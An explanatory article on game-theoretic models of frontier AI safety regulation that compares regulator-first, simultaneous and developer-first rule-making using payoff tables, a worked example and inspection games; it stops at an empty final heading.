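# Leader-follower versus simultaneous rule-making for frontier AI safety standards

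## What does it mean for a regulator to move first?

A safety standard for frontier AI is a requirement that a public authority places on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as a minimum amount of testing or level of protection against misuse. Economists and computer scientists study these standards with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Every such model must specify an order of play. The regulator may set the standard first and developers respond, both sides may choose without seeing the other's choice, or developers may act first and the regulator write the rule afterwards. The order can change which standard is best and how much safety results, though in some models it makes no difference.

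### The players and what they want

The regulator sets the standard and, in some models, how often it checks and how heavily it fines. A developer, meaning a company that builds or adapts AI systems, chooses how much to spend on safety and on speed or performance. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) is an early formal version of this setup. In it, firms maximise their return from AI, which includes competitiveness and long-term value as well as profit, while the regulator minimises the risks that AI development creates. These aims are not exact opposites, so some outcomes are better for both sides than others.

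The aims differ because a developer pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. A round of testing might cost a developer 3, save it 2 in expected lawsuits and lost customers, and save everyone else 10 in expected harm. Society would gain 9, but the developer would lose 1, so it would skip the test. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that AI firms tend to play down long-term risks because they can take short-term profits without bearing the full cost of those risks.

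The private interest in safety is usually smaller than the public interest, but rarely zero. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, let a product's revenue depend on its safety as well as its performance, so developers in their model may invest in safety even without regulation. Competition can weaken that incentive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses when two profit-maximising AI firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate in between. A race is one equilibrium of the model, and when the danger rises linearly with the gap between capability and safety, it remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

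### One table, three orders of play

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) traces the idea that going first can be an advantage to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that one of two competing firms can raise its profit by committing to a larger output than it would choose if both decided at once. Thomas Schelling extended the idea to military conflict and social life in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate the advantage with a small payoff table for two rival firms. The same numbers work for a regulator and a developer once the rows and columns are relabeled. In each cell, the first number is the regulator's payoff and the second is the developer's.

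| | Developer does minimal safety work | Developer does full safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator sets a light standard** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Regulator sets a strict standard** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

A strict standard requires staff and delays products whatever the developer does, so the regulator does better with a light standard (the top row) in both columns. The developer prefers minimal work under a light standard. Under a strict one, minimal work brings a penalty, so the developer prefers full work, which gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1.

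A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, and it is the usual solution when players can't see each other's choices. This game has only one. The regulator does better with the light standard whatever the developer does, and the developer's best response to a light standard is minimal work, so each side gets 6.

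If the regulator goes first, the two sides play a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. We solve it by *backward induction*, starting from the last move and working back. If the standard is light, the developer will do minimal work and the regulator will get 6. If it is strict, the developer will do full work and the regulator will get 7. So the regulator chooses the strict standard, and the payoffs are 7 for the regulator and 2 for the developer. The regulator gains 1 from leading, and the developer loses 4.

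The payoffs are the same in both games, but a regulator that moves first chooses the best standard by anticipating how the developer will respond to it, whereas in the simultaneous game it treats the developer's behaviour as fixed. Zhang and colleagues describe the first mover's choice as "the best response to the best response".

In the third order, the developer moves first. The regulator will choose the light standard whatever the developer does, because that gives the regulator 6 rather than 4 in one case and 10 rather than 7 in the other. The developer therefore does minimal work, which gives it 6 rather than 4. This is the same outcome as when they move simultaneously, but with other payoffs the three orders can produce three different outcomes.

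Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, point out that a leader with one follower can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, and can often find a better one. Von Stengel and Zamir (2009), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a version of this for two-player games with finitely many options in which players may also randomise. They showed that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as in the simultaneous game. Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players, which limits their use for an industry with several frontier developers. The guarantee also covers only the leader's own payoff, so it extends to safety only as far as the regulator's payoff includes safety.

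Which order to assume depends partly on one's judgement of the sector. Zhang and colleagues would let firms lead in most civilian uses, where mistakes do little harm (their example is a poor shopping recommendation) and officials cannot foresee how the technology will develop. They would have the regulator lead in military and safety-critical fields, and for any AI system above some capability threshold. They argue for the order they consider desirable and do not establish which one actually prevails.

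"Regulator first" also covers two different set-ups. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, the regulator has an objective and optimises it. Laufer and colleagues let the regulator be either a third player or an outside announcement at the start of the game. Developers respond to the announcement in either case. But if it comes from outside the game, the model shows what each standard would do but not which one a regulator would pick, because it doesn't solve the regulator's optimisation problem.

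### Information and commitment, not dates

The order of play depends on what each player knows when it chooses, not just on who chooses first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this with two businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, the game is simultaneous.

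Leading therefore requires two things. The first is that the follower can see the move. If a regulator fixes a strict enforcement threshold in January but keeps it confidential, a developer planning its safety work in June has to guess what the threshold is. The developer knows that the regulator does better with a light standard whatever the developer does, so it guesses light and does minimal work. Expecting this, the regulator has no reason to choose the strict standard, and the outcome is back at 6 and 6, as if both had chosen simultaneously. Economists dispute how much of the leader's advantage remains when developers get only a noisy signal of a rule or have to pay to find out what it is.

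The second requirement is commitment. Bošanský and colleagues define the leader as a player that announces its strategy publicly and cannot undo it. Suppose instead that the regulator announces the strict standard but can amend it after the developer has acted. The regulator then moves last in the game, even though it announced the standard first. If the developer has done full safety work, the regulator gets 10 by relaxing the standard and 7 by keeping it, so it relaxes, which leaves the developer with 4. A developer that expects this does minimal work. The regulator still relaxes, because it gets 6 by doing so and 4 by keeping the standard, so the announcement achieves nothing.

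Most real laws fall between a fixed rule and full discretion. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) model this in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*. The leader first commits to a set of actions, and then both players act at the same time, with the leader choosing only from its set. The leader has full commitment if every available set contains a single action, and the game is simultaneous if the only available set contains every action. When the sets divide the leader's options into separate ranges, its payoff lies between its payoffs in those two cases, but with more irregular sets it can do worse than in simultaneous play.

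Coarse ranges can also make the leader overshoot. In one of the paper's examples, with two identical firms, the leader would produce 5/11 in simultaneous play and 1 under full commitment. If it can choose only between the ranges "below 3/2" and "3/2 and above", it takes the higher range and produces 3/2. That is more than the 1 it would prefer, but it still earns more than in simultaneous play. A legislature that can choose only between broad bands of stringency might overshoot in the same way.

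Whether a partly fixed rule commits the regulator also depends on which way the rule can still be changed. Bizzotto and colleagues cite earlier models in which a player can set a lower bound on its later action but remain free to go higher. In the payoff table, the regulator is always tempted to relax the rule, so a law that officials may tighten but never loosen would be as effective a commitment as a completely fixed one. Such a law would not commit a regulator that is tempted to tighten the rule after developers have made investments they cannot recover.

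### Simultaneous play with a hard floor

In the table's cell for a strict standard and minimal safety work, the developer is in breach of the standard. Its payoff is 1 because it can ignore the standard and accept the penalty. Many people instead picture a safety standard as a *floor* below which no product exists. With that kind of standard, the table would not include this cell.

If the regulator moves first, a strict standard can remove the option of minimal safety work without causing a problem in the model, because the developer sees the standard and chooses from the options that remain. Laufer and colleagues model their safety floor this way. They describe strict penalties for non-compliance, but in their mathematics the developer picks its safety level β subject to β ≥ θ, where θ is the floor the regulator has already announced. In simultaneous play, the same floor leaves the game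 incomplete, because the developer may pick minimal work while the regulator picks the strict standard. The rules exclude that combination, and the model has no payoff for it.

Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, make the general objection that it is hard to imagine two players choosing at once and the constraint that links their choices then just happening to hold. Such a set-up is therefore technically a "pseudo-game". It becomes a proper leader-follower game when the players move in sequence and only the second player's options depend on the first player's choice.

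The mathematical solution concept for the simultaneous version is the *generalised Nash equilibrium*, in which each side's choice is the best of those that the other side's choice permits. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) acknowledges that players could still end up with a forbidden combination, but does not pursue the problem. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) defends the framework on the grounds that it has no notion of time and that an equilibrium is simply a state no player would want to leave on its own. This reasonably describes where a system could settle, but it does not explain how a regulator and a developer who cannot see each other's choices would get there. The framework can also imply that the developer restricts the regulator, since minimal safety work would make the strict standard unavailable, and no legislature works under that limit.

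Simultaneous play may also have too many equilibria to provide a single outcome to compare with moving first. In an example from Goktas and Greenwald, one player chooses x to minimise x² + y + 1 and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both variables between −1 and 1 and x + y no greater than zero. The value is 3/4 if the player choosing x moves first and 3 if the player choosing y does. If they move simultaneously, the generalised equilibria give every value from 1 to 3. Without the constraint on x + y, either order would give 2.

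Modellers who want a simultaneous game usually let developers breach the standard and pay a fine. Suppose a developer that chooses safety level s earns 20 + 4s − s². With no rule, it picks s = 2. With a standard of 6 and a fine of k per unit of shortfall, its best choice is 2 + k/2, up to the standard itself. A fine of 2 per unit raises its choice only to 3, and full compliance takes a fine of 8. Every combination of standard and safety level then has a payoff, and the hard floor is the special case in which the fine is too large for any developer to risk.

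The same formula covers audits. If the fine is 8 per unit but the regulator inspects only one developer in four, the expected fine is 2 per unit, and a developer that cares only about average outcomes again stops at 3. Zhang and colleagues model regulation more generally, as a cost in the firm's objective that depends on the rules and on how the firm's AI performs on measures such as robustness and security.

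How rules are enforced affects any comparison between leader-follower and simultaneous rule-making. If a model gives the leading regulator an unbreakable minimum standard and the simultaneous regulator a modest fine, a difference in safety could come from either enforcement or timing.

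## When does anticipating developers' responses change the best standard?

If payoffs and enforcement stay the same, leading and moving simultaneously differ by only one term in the regulator's calculation. The sign of that term determines whether a leading regulator sets a stricter or looser standard.

### The response term

Let s be the strictness of the standard and x the amount of safety work a developer chooses to do. The regulator's payoff is W(s, x), and x(s) is the developer's best response to a standard of strictness s. Let W_s be the change in the regulator's payoff when s rises slightly and x stays the same, and W_x the change when x rises slightly and s stays the same. The change in the developer's safety work for each extra unit of strictness is x′(s).

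In simultaneous play, the regulator can't influence x. It raises s until a further increase would bring no gain at the current x, while the developer plays its own best response:

W_s = 0, with x = x(s).

A leader knows that a different s will bring about a different x, so it maximises W(s, x(s)). By the chain rule, its best standard satisfies:

W_s + W_x · x′(s) = 0.

The extra term, W_x · x′(s), is the *response term*, which multiplies the shift in the developer's behaviour by how much the regulator cares about that shift. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020), a paper on algorithms that search for equilibria, gives the same condition for leaders in general. It sets the total derivative of the leader's payoff to zero, treating the follower's choice as a function of the leader's.

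The change in the regulator's payoff between light and strict standards can be split in the same way, although the payoff table has too few options for calculus. Moving from light to strict lowers the regulator's payoff by 2 (from 6 to 4) if the developer sticks to minimal safety work. The developer's switch to full safety work then raises it by 3 (from 4 to 7). In simultaneous play, the regulator counts only the loss of 2, so it stays with the light standard. A regulator that moves first counts both effects and gains 1 by choosing the strict standard.

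The size of x′(s) depends on the developer's payoff, D(s, x). At the developer's best choice, D_x = 0, so slightly more safety work would bring it no gain. Differentiating this with respect to s gives x′(s) = −D_xs / D_xx. Since D_xx is negative at a maximum, x′(s) has the same sign as D_xs, which measures how a stricter standard changes the developer's gain from a little more safety work. A standard can therefore be very expensive for a developer without changing how much safety work it does. For example, a flat licence fee lowers D but leaves D_xs at zero, so a developer that stays in business does as much as before.

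The variable x can also stand for something that the regulator wants less of, such as the speed at which a developer trains new models. That gives four cases:

| | A stricter standard raises x | A stricter standard lowers x |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator wants more x (e.g. safety work)** | Leader is stricter than in simultaneous play | Leader is looser |
| **Regulator wants less x (e.g. speed)** | Leader is looser | Leader is stricter |

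The top right cell is *crowding out*, in which a stricter requirement reduces developers' own safety work. In the bottom right cell, the standard slows developers down, which the regulator wants, so both factors are negative and their product is positive. These comparisons assume that the leader's payoff has a single peak as s varies. If it has several, the best standard may be at a distant peak that the slope at the simultaneous equilibrium does not indicate.

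### A worked example

Suppose the developer's payoff is x + ksx − x²/2 − s and the regulator's is W = x + s − s²/2. The numbers are made up for illustration. The developer gains x from its safety work (through fewer lawsuits, say), pays x²/2 for it, and pays s to comply with the standard. The regulator values both the safety work and the standard, and s²/2 represents the drawbacks of strictness, such as inspectors' salaries and delays to useful products.

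The term ksx links the two choices. If k is positive, a stricter standard makes the developer's own safety work more worthwhile, perhaps because mandatory tests reveal flaws that the developer can fix cheaply. If k is negative, the standard crowds out that work, perhaps because engineers spend their time on compliance reports instead.

The developer's best response to a standard s is x(s) = 1 + ks, so x′(s) = k. The regulator's objective W has partial derivatives W_s = 1 − s and W_x = 1. In simultaneous play, the regulator takes x as given and sets s = 1, whatever k is. A regulator that moves first accounts for the developer's response, so it solves 1 − s + k = 0 and sets s = 1 + k.

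| | k = 0.5, simultaneous | k = 0.5, regulator leads | k = −0.5, simultaneous | k = −0.5, regulator leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (s) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Developer's safety work (x) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Regulator's payoff (W) | 2.0 | 2.125 | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.125 | 0.031 | −0.875 | −0.219 |

If k = 0, both orders give s = 1, x = 1 and W = 1.5.

Leading raises the regulator's payoff by 0.125 in both cases, but it doesn't always raise safety. Total safety, measured as the sum of the standard and the developer's own work, rises from 2.5 to 3.25 when k = 0.5 but falls from 1.5 to 1.25 when k = −0.5. The regulator still gains when k = −0.5 because the cost of strictness falls by more than safety does, from 0.5 to 0.125. Someone who cared only about total safety would prefer simultaneous play in that case.

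The developer always prefers a looser standard in this example, so it gains when leading loosens the regulator's standard and loses when leading tightens it. With k = −0.5, both sides are better off if the regulator leads. The regulator in effect promises a looser standard than it will want once the safety work is done, and the developer does more work because of that promise. The promise has to be binding, because once x is 0.75, the regulator would get 1.25 by going back to s = 1 but only 1.125 by keeping its promise.

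Leading shifts the standard by k but raises the regulator's payoff by only k²/2. With k = 0.1, the standard is 10% stricter and the payoff rises by 0.005. If developers respond only weakly, the order of play can noticeably change the standard while barely affecting the regulator's payoff.

To gain from moving first, the leader also needs a good enough estimate of k. If its estimate is k̂, it sets s = 1 + k̂, and it beats its simultaneous payoff only if k̂ lies between 0 and 2k. The estimate must therefore have the right sign and be less than twice the true value in magnitude. Suppose the regulator expects the standard to encourage safety work (k̂ = 0.5), but the standard actually crowds it out (k = −0.5). The regulator sets s = 1.5, the developer's safety work drops to 0.25, and W is 0.625. If the regulator had ignored the response, W would have been 1.0.

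The negative payoffs in the table depend on the assumption that the developer can't leave the market. If it could leave and earn zero, then with k = −0.5 it would stay only if the standard were about 0.34 or lower. A regulator that moves first would announce that standard and get about 1.11, almost as much as before. In simultaneous play, the developer would expect s = 1 and leave. If the regulator then gets nothing, the ability to commit is worth about 1.11 to it, compared with 0.125 when the developer can't leave.

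### When the order makes no difference

The response term is zero if either of its factors is zero. The first possibility is that the developer's response doesn't vary with s. This happens when k = 0, but it can also happen when the developer is unable to do more safety work. Suppose k = 0.5 but the developer has only enough qualified staff for x = 1.2. It reaches that limit at a standard of 0.4, and making the standard stricter than that doesn't increase its safety work. The regulator then sets s = 1 in either order.

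The follower's response only has to be flat at the simultaneous equilibrium for the leader-follower equilibrium to coincide with it. *Functional Dynamics by Intention Recognition in Iterated Games* (2018) uses the two factors to predict whether the equilibria coincide. In one of its games, the leader's payoff falls at a rate of 1 as the follower's action rises, so the response matters to the leader. The cross-derivative of the follower's payoff at the simultaneous equilibrium is (1 + r)(1 − r), where r is a parameter of the game. This is zero at r = 1, where the equilibria coincide, but they differ for r above 1.

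A regulator that studied only small changes to a low hard floor could wrongly conclude that developers don't respond to floors. Suppose a developer would choose a safety level of 2 without any rule. It won't react if the floor rises from 1 to 1.5, because it already exceeds both. Once the floor passes 2, the developer has to raise its safety level by as much as the floor rises.

The second factor is zero if the regulator doesn't care about small changes in the developer's choice, as when it wants developers to reach some target and attaches no value to small changes around it. The factor is also zero when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as in a zero-sum game. Then W = −D, and since the developer has already chosen x so that D_x = 0, W_x must be zero too. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* points out that in zero-sum games the simultaneous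 conditions already make the leader's total derivative zero. The same is true if the two sides have identical payoffs. The response term therefore matters when interests overlap only in part, as they do for a regulator and a company that both want to avoid accidents but disagree about how much to spend on preventing them.

The argument from D_x = 0 assumes that the developer is free to adjust x in either direction. Goktas and Greenwald's zero-sum example, in which the value depended on who moved first, doesn't contradict this argument, because the first player's choice in that example limited the second player's options.

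The order may also make no difference because the regulator's best standard is at a *corner*, meaning at the limit of what the law allows. Suppose a statute caps s at 0.4 in the worked example. The regulator would prefer a higher standard in both orders and for both values of k, so it always chooses 0.4, even though the response term isn't zero. A cap of 1 removes the difference only when k = 0.5. The leader would then prefer 1.5 but is limited to 1, the same standard as in simultaneous play. With k = −0.5, the leader prefers 0.5, which the cap allows, so the order still matters.

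### Why a leader does at least as well, and where that fails

A leader can always choose what it would have chosen in simultaneous play. In the worked example with k = 0.5, the leader could announce s = 1 and get 2.0, but it announces s = 1.5 because that gives it more.

This argument assumes that the leader can commit to whatever it would have done in simultaneous play, which may include choosing at random. Suppose a regulator has time to test a model's safeguards against either cyber misuse or biological misuse, and the developer has time to prepare for only one of the tests. The regulator gets 1 if it tests the area that the developer neglected and 0 otherwise, and the developer wants the opposite. In the simultaneous equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and the regulator gets 0.5 on average. If the regulator must publicly commit to one area first, the developer prepares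 for that area and the regulator gets 0, which is worse than in simultaneous play. The regulator can get back to 0.5 by announcing that it will toss a coin and keeping the result secret until the test, which is also the logic of random audits.

Game theorists call a definite choice a *pure strategy* and a lottery over choices a *mixed strategy*. Von Stengel and Zamir proved their guarantee for two-player games in which the leader can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower sees the odds before responding. It covers every Nash equilibrium and every *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

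A lottery can also improve on a commitment that already beats simultaneous play. In the table for light and strict standards, the regulator got 6 in simultaneous play and 7 by committing to the strict standard. Suppose it instead commits to apply the strict standard to each new model with probability two-thirds, and the developer has to do its safety work before the draw. Minimal and full safety work then give the developer the same expected payoff, about 2.67. If it does full work, the regulator gets 10 a third of the time and 7 otherwise, for an average of 8. The developer also gets more than the 2 it received when the regulator committed to the strict standard.

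Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, proved a general result that explains why the lottery is the better commitment. The result covers two-player games with finitely many options and without certain ties. If the leader's best commitment in such a game is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. So if some commitment gives the leader more than every Nash equilibrium does, the best commitment must be random. In the table, committing to the strict standard beats the only Nash equilibrium, so the strict standard can't be the best commitment once lotteries are available.

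The result doesn't carry over to the worked example, where the regulator can choose any level of strictness. The developer responds only to the average standard it expects, while the regulator's cost, s²/2, is higher on average if s varies. Replacing a fixed standard with a lottery that has the same average would therefore leave the developer's safety work unchanged and raise the regulator's expected cost. The best commitment is a single fixed standard, which still beats simultaneous play. Whether a regulator should randomise depends partly on whether it can set its standard at any level or has to pick from a few options.

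Authorities in other fields already make commitments similar to a public lottery over safety rules. Bošanský and colleagues describe algorithms that plan patrols at airports and ports in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The defender commits to a randomised schedule, assuming that an attacker will watch the patrols and work out the odds before choosing a target.

When a lottery leaves the developer indifferent, the regulator's payoff depends on which option the developer chooses. In the table, at a probability of exactly two-thirds, the regulator gets 8 if the developer does full safety work but only about 4.67 if it does minimal work. Leonardos and Melolidakis explain that the leader can usually avoid the worse outcome by giving up a little. At a probability of 0.68, full work is strictly better for the developer, and the regulator still gets 7.96. In some games, though, no small adjustment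 breaks the tie. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), an earlier report on the same problem, showed that the leader's possible payoffs then form an interval rather than a single number.

Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players, partly because the followers also respond to each other. Suppose that, under a given standard, two developers each earn 3 if both test carefully and 2 if both rush, while a developer that rushes alone earns 2.5 and leaves the other with 0. Careful testing by both is an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to rushing would earn 2.5 instead of 3. Rushing by both is also an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to testing would earn 0 instead of 2. A regulator that announces this standard first may get either outcome, so it could do worse than in a simultaneous equilibrium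 where both developers test. If the developers have only one equilibrium under each standard, the regulator can do at least as well by leading as in simultaneous play.

Leonardos and Melolidakis derive conditions under which the follower, in a game where each player has two options, is worse off than in every equilibrium of simultaneous play. They also analyse the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two people claim compensation and whoever claims less earns a bonus. Its only Nash equilibrium is bad for both players. If one player commits first to the best mixed strategy, both get the same payoff, and the outcome is close to how people play the game in experiments.

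### Should regulators or firms lead?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the leader's advantage makes the choice of leader a critical decision, and they set up the problem for both cases. Let ω be the rules and π a firm's strategy, which covers its investment, research and deployment. The regulator wants to minimise a loss L and the firm wants to maximise its return J. Slightly simplified, the two problems are:

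- Regulator leads: choose ω to minimise L(π\*(ω), ω), where π\*(ω) is the strategy that maximises J under rules ω.
- Firm leads: choose π to maximise J(π, ω\*(π)), where ω\*(π) is the set of rules that minimises L given strategy π.

In each problem, the leader has to solve the follower's problem before it can solve its own. If we write −L as W, ω as s and π as x, the regulator's version is the same as maximising W(s, x(s)). Zhang and colleagues also assume that a follower who is indifferent between options chooses the one the leader prefers. In the lottery example above, that assumption is worth more than 3 points to the regulator, unless the regulator shifts the odds slightly to break the tie.

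Their two criteria for choosing a leader, the field of use and the system's capability, can conflict. A simple diagnostic program in a hospital is safety-critical, which favors having the regulator lead, but it falls below any plausible capability threshold, and below the threshold their default is for firms to lead. They acknowledge that the criteria produce four combinations but don't say which criterion takes priority.

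The main weakness of the framework is that L and J remain abstract. Without formulas for them, nobody can calculate W_x or x′(s), determine whether a leading regulator should be stricter or looser than one that moves simultaneously, or find the optimal standard. Zhang and colleagues promise a case study of autonomous driving but instead describe two general types of game. In one, the leader adds rewards that steer the follower. In the other, the firm makes a series of decisions after the regulator has set the rules. They leave computing the equilibria to future work. In simple cases, the obstacle is the missing payoffs rather than the computation, since Bošanský and colleagues report that efficient algorithms exist for one-shot games with a finite list of options. Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, specify cost functions for developers along a supply chain and use them to derive the developers'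 responses to a safety floor.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for their choice of leader rather than deriving it. They favor a leader-follower model partly because agencies and firms decide at different times, but that alone doesn't make either side a leader. They argue that firms should lead in civilian fields because experimentation is valuable and officials can foresee little. Both reasons are sensible, but neither appears in L or J.

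In the worked example, a developer that leads anticipates that the regulator will choose s = 1 whatever x is, so the outcome is the same as in simultaneous play. Moving the lead from the regulator to the developer therefore lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.125, whether k is 0.5 or −0.5. The developer gains 0.094 when k = 0.5, so the two sides disagree about who should lead, but it loses 0.656 when k = −0.5, so both want the regulator to lead. Whether they agree depends on the sign of k, and knowing whether a field is civilian or military is little help in predicting that sign.

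Even a full derivation of this kind would show only which order each side prefers, not how one of them becomes the leader. In a 1993 model by Hamilton and Slutsky, the order of moves emerges from an earlier stage of the game. Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that adding a stage with its own rules resolves the issue, and they think nobody has yet given a conclusive answer.

*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further than Zhang and colleagues by computing outcomes for actual machine-learning models. The players in its game are two regulators, one for fairness and one for privacy, and a company that trains a classifier. Each regulator sets a limit and fines the company in proportion to any excess. The company tries to minimise the classifier's error rate plus the fines. The main comparison uses a classifier that guesses a person's gender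 from a photograph.

When the company moved first instead of the regulators, the classifier's accuracy and the share of queries it answered were each about 5 percentage points higher. The gap between demographic groups in its predictions grew by only 0.02, but its *privacy budget* rose by 4. This budget limits how much one person's training data can change the probability of a given output, so a lower budget means stronger protection. Because the scale is logarithmic, an increase of 4 multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by about 55. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify their requirements first.

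Their result supports the idea of a first-mover advantage, but it doesn't measure the response term. They compare leading with following and don't include simultaneous play, and their leader doesn't solve W_s + W_x · x′(s) = 0. In their simulation, the first mover's advantage comes from picking its preferred starting point among the achievable combinations of accuracy, fairness and privacy. The parties then take turns making small adjustments that lower their own losses, without accounting for how the others will react.

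They also tested regulators who set limits without considering the company's response and, expecting it to comply, announced no fines. In all four versions, which covered two training methods and several datasets, the classifier met the limits at first but eventually violated the fairness or the privacy limit as the company improved its own results. This shows what can happen when a regulator ignores the company's response, but the violations may be due as much to the absence of fines as to the regulator's failure to anticipate that response.

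Yaghini and colleagues also partly answer how a regulator could learn the equivalent of k. A company has no reason to reveal how much a fine would influence it, so they propose that the regulator train its own models for the same task and measure how much accuracy a company gains by relaxing fairness or privacy. The regulator can then set fines that cancel out the gain. A company will treat fines that are too low as a cost of doing business, and it may leave the market if they are too high. The regulator needs data similar to the company's and the ability to train comparable models, which is realistic for a face classifier but much harder for a frontier model.

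## What happens when regulator and developers choose at the same time?

A simultaneous game fits the enforcement of a safety standard better than it fits the writing of one. A regulator has to publish its standard so that developers can follow it. In enforcement, each side acts without seeing the other's choice, because a surprise audit works only if developers don't know when it will come, and a developer that cuts corners doesn't disclose it. A fine deters a developer only if it expects to be caught.

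### An inspection game

In an *inspection game*, an authority decides whether to check and the inspected party decides whether to comply. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

Suppose a safety standard is already in force. A developer gets 0 if it complies, 2 if it breaches the standard and the regulator doesn't audit, and −8 if it breaches and the regulator does, since an audit in this example always finds a breach. An audit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1. An undetected breach lowers it by 10, and a detected one by 5 because the regulator can still limit the harm. The numbers are made up for illustration. The first number in each cell is the regulator's payoff.

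| | Developer complies | Developer breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator audits** | −1, 0 | −6, −8 |
| **Regulator doesn't audit** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

In every cell, one side would rather switch. If the developer complies, the regulator would rather save the cost of the audit. Without audits, the developer would rather breach. The regulator would then rather audit, which makes the developer want to comply again. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random.

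Let p be the probability of an audit and q the probability of a breach. The developer will randomise only if breaching and complying are worth the same to it, so 2(1 − p) − 8p = 0, which gives p = 0.2. The regulator gets −1 − 5q from auditing and −10q from not auditing, which are equal when q = 0.2. In simultaneous play, audits and breaches therefore each occur 20% of the time. The regulator's average payoff is −2 and the developer's is 0.

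### Announcing the audit rate

Suppose the regulator publicly commits to auditing with a probability of 21% but keeps the result of each draw secret. A breach would bring the developer 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8 = −0.1 on average, so it complies. The regulator's only loss then comes from auditing, which gives it an average payoff of −0.21. It can get arbitrarily close to −0.2 by lowering the audit rate toward 20%.

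The audit rate rises by one percentage point, but breaches fall from one in five to none, and the regulator avoids about nine-tenths of its loss. The developer's payoff is 0 in both cases.

Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) introduced the idea, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves it for any two-by-two game with the same circular preferences. The proof also requires the regulator to prefer compliance to a breach when it audits at the equilibrium rate. In the example, a 20% audit rate gives the regulator −0.2 if the developer complies and −9.2 if it breaches. The simultaneous payoff of −2 is the average of these, weighted 80% and 20%. By leading, the regulator gets −0.2 every time.

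In simultaneous play, the regulator would gain nothing by raising its audit rate to 21%, because the developer wouldn't see the change. Once the rate is public, the developer always breaches if it is below 20% and never does if it is above 20%. The response term in the previous section applies only to smooth reactions, so it can't describe this jump.

Inspection games also give a reason for the regulator rather than the developer to lead. In Maschler's model, the inspected party has already promised to perform a duty, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word, but the inspector can announce how likely it is to inspect. A developer subject to a safety law is in a similar position to the inspected party, since it can hardly announce how often it will break the law.

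The order of play also determines what fines and better audits achieve. The table shows the results of changing one number in the example at a time. When the regulator moves first, its audit rate is always slightly above the one shown.

| | Audit rate | Breach rate, simultaneous | Regulator's payoff, simultaneous | Regulator's payoff, leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 20% | −2 | −0.2 |
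| A detected breach costs the developer 18 instead of 8 | 10% | 20% | −2 | −0.1 |
| An audit costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 10% | −1 | −0.1 |
| An audit finds only half of all breaches | 40% | 40% | −4 | −0.4 |

When the regulator and developers choose at the same time, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce breaches. In equilibrium, developers breach just often enough to make the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so the breach rate depends only on the regulator's payoffs, which don't include the penalty. A heavier penalty lets the regulator audit less but leaves it no better off. A regulator that moves first does benefit, because it can deter every breach with half as many audits. Cheaper audits help whether the regulator moves first or at the same time as developers.

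A regulator that moves first has to know roughly how much the developer would gain from an undetected breach. Suppose the gain is 3 instead of 2. The deterrent rate is then 3/11, or about 27%. If the regulator announced 21%, the developer would certainly breach, and the regulator would get about −9.2, far worse than in simultaneous play. The regulator loses much less by announcing too high a rate. A rate of 30% would deter the developer and lose the regulator 0.3, and even auditing every time would lose it only 1, half its loss in simultaneous play. A regulator that is unsure of the developer's gain should therefore choose a higher rate, if it has the staff.

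The regulator also has to keep auditing once everyone complies, although each audit then costs 1 and finds nothing. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" or similar device that triggers inspections with a verifiable probability, so that outsiders can confirm that the inspector follows its announced odds.

Audits can also wrongly flag a developer that has complied. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspections that can raise such false alarms and whose procedures the inspector announces to the inspected party in advance. Under what they call reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies.

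### When developers can count the audits

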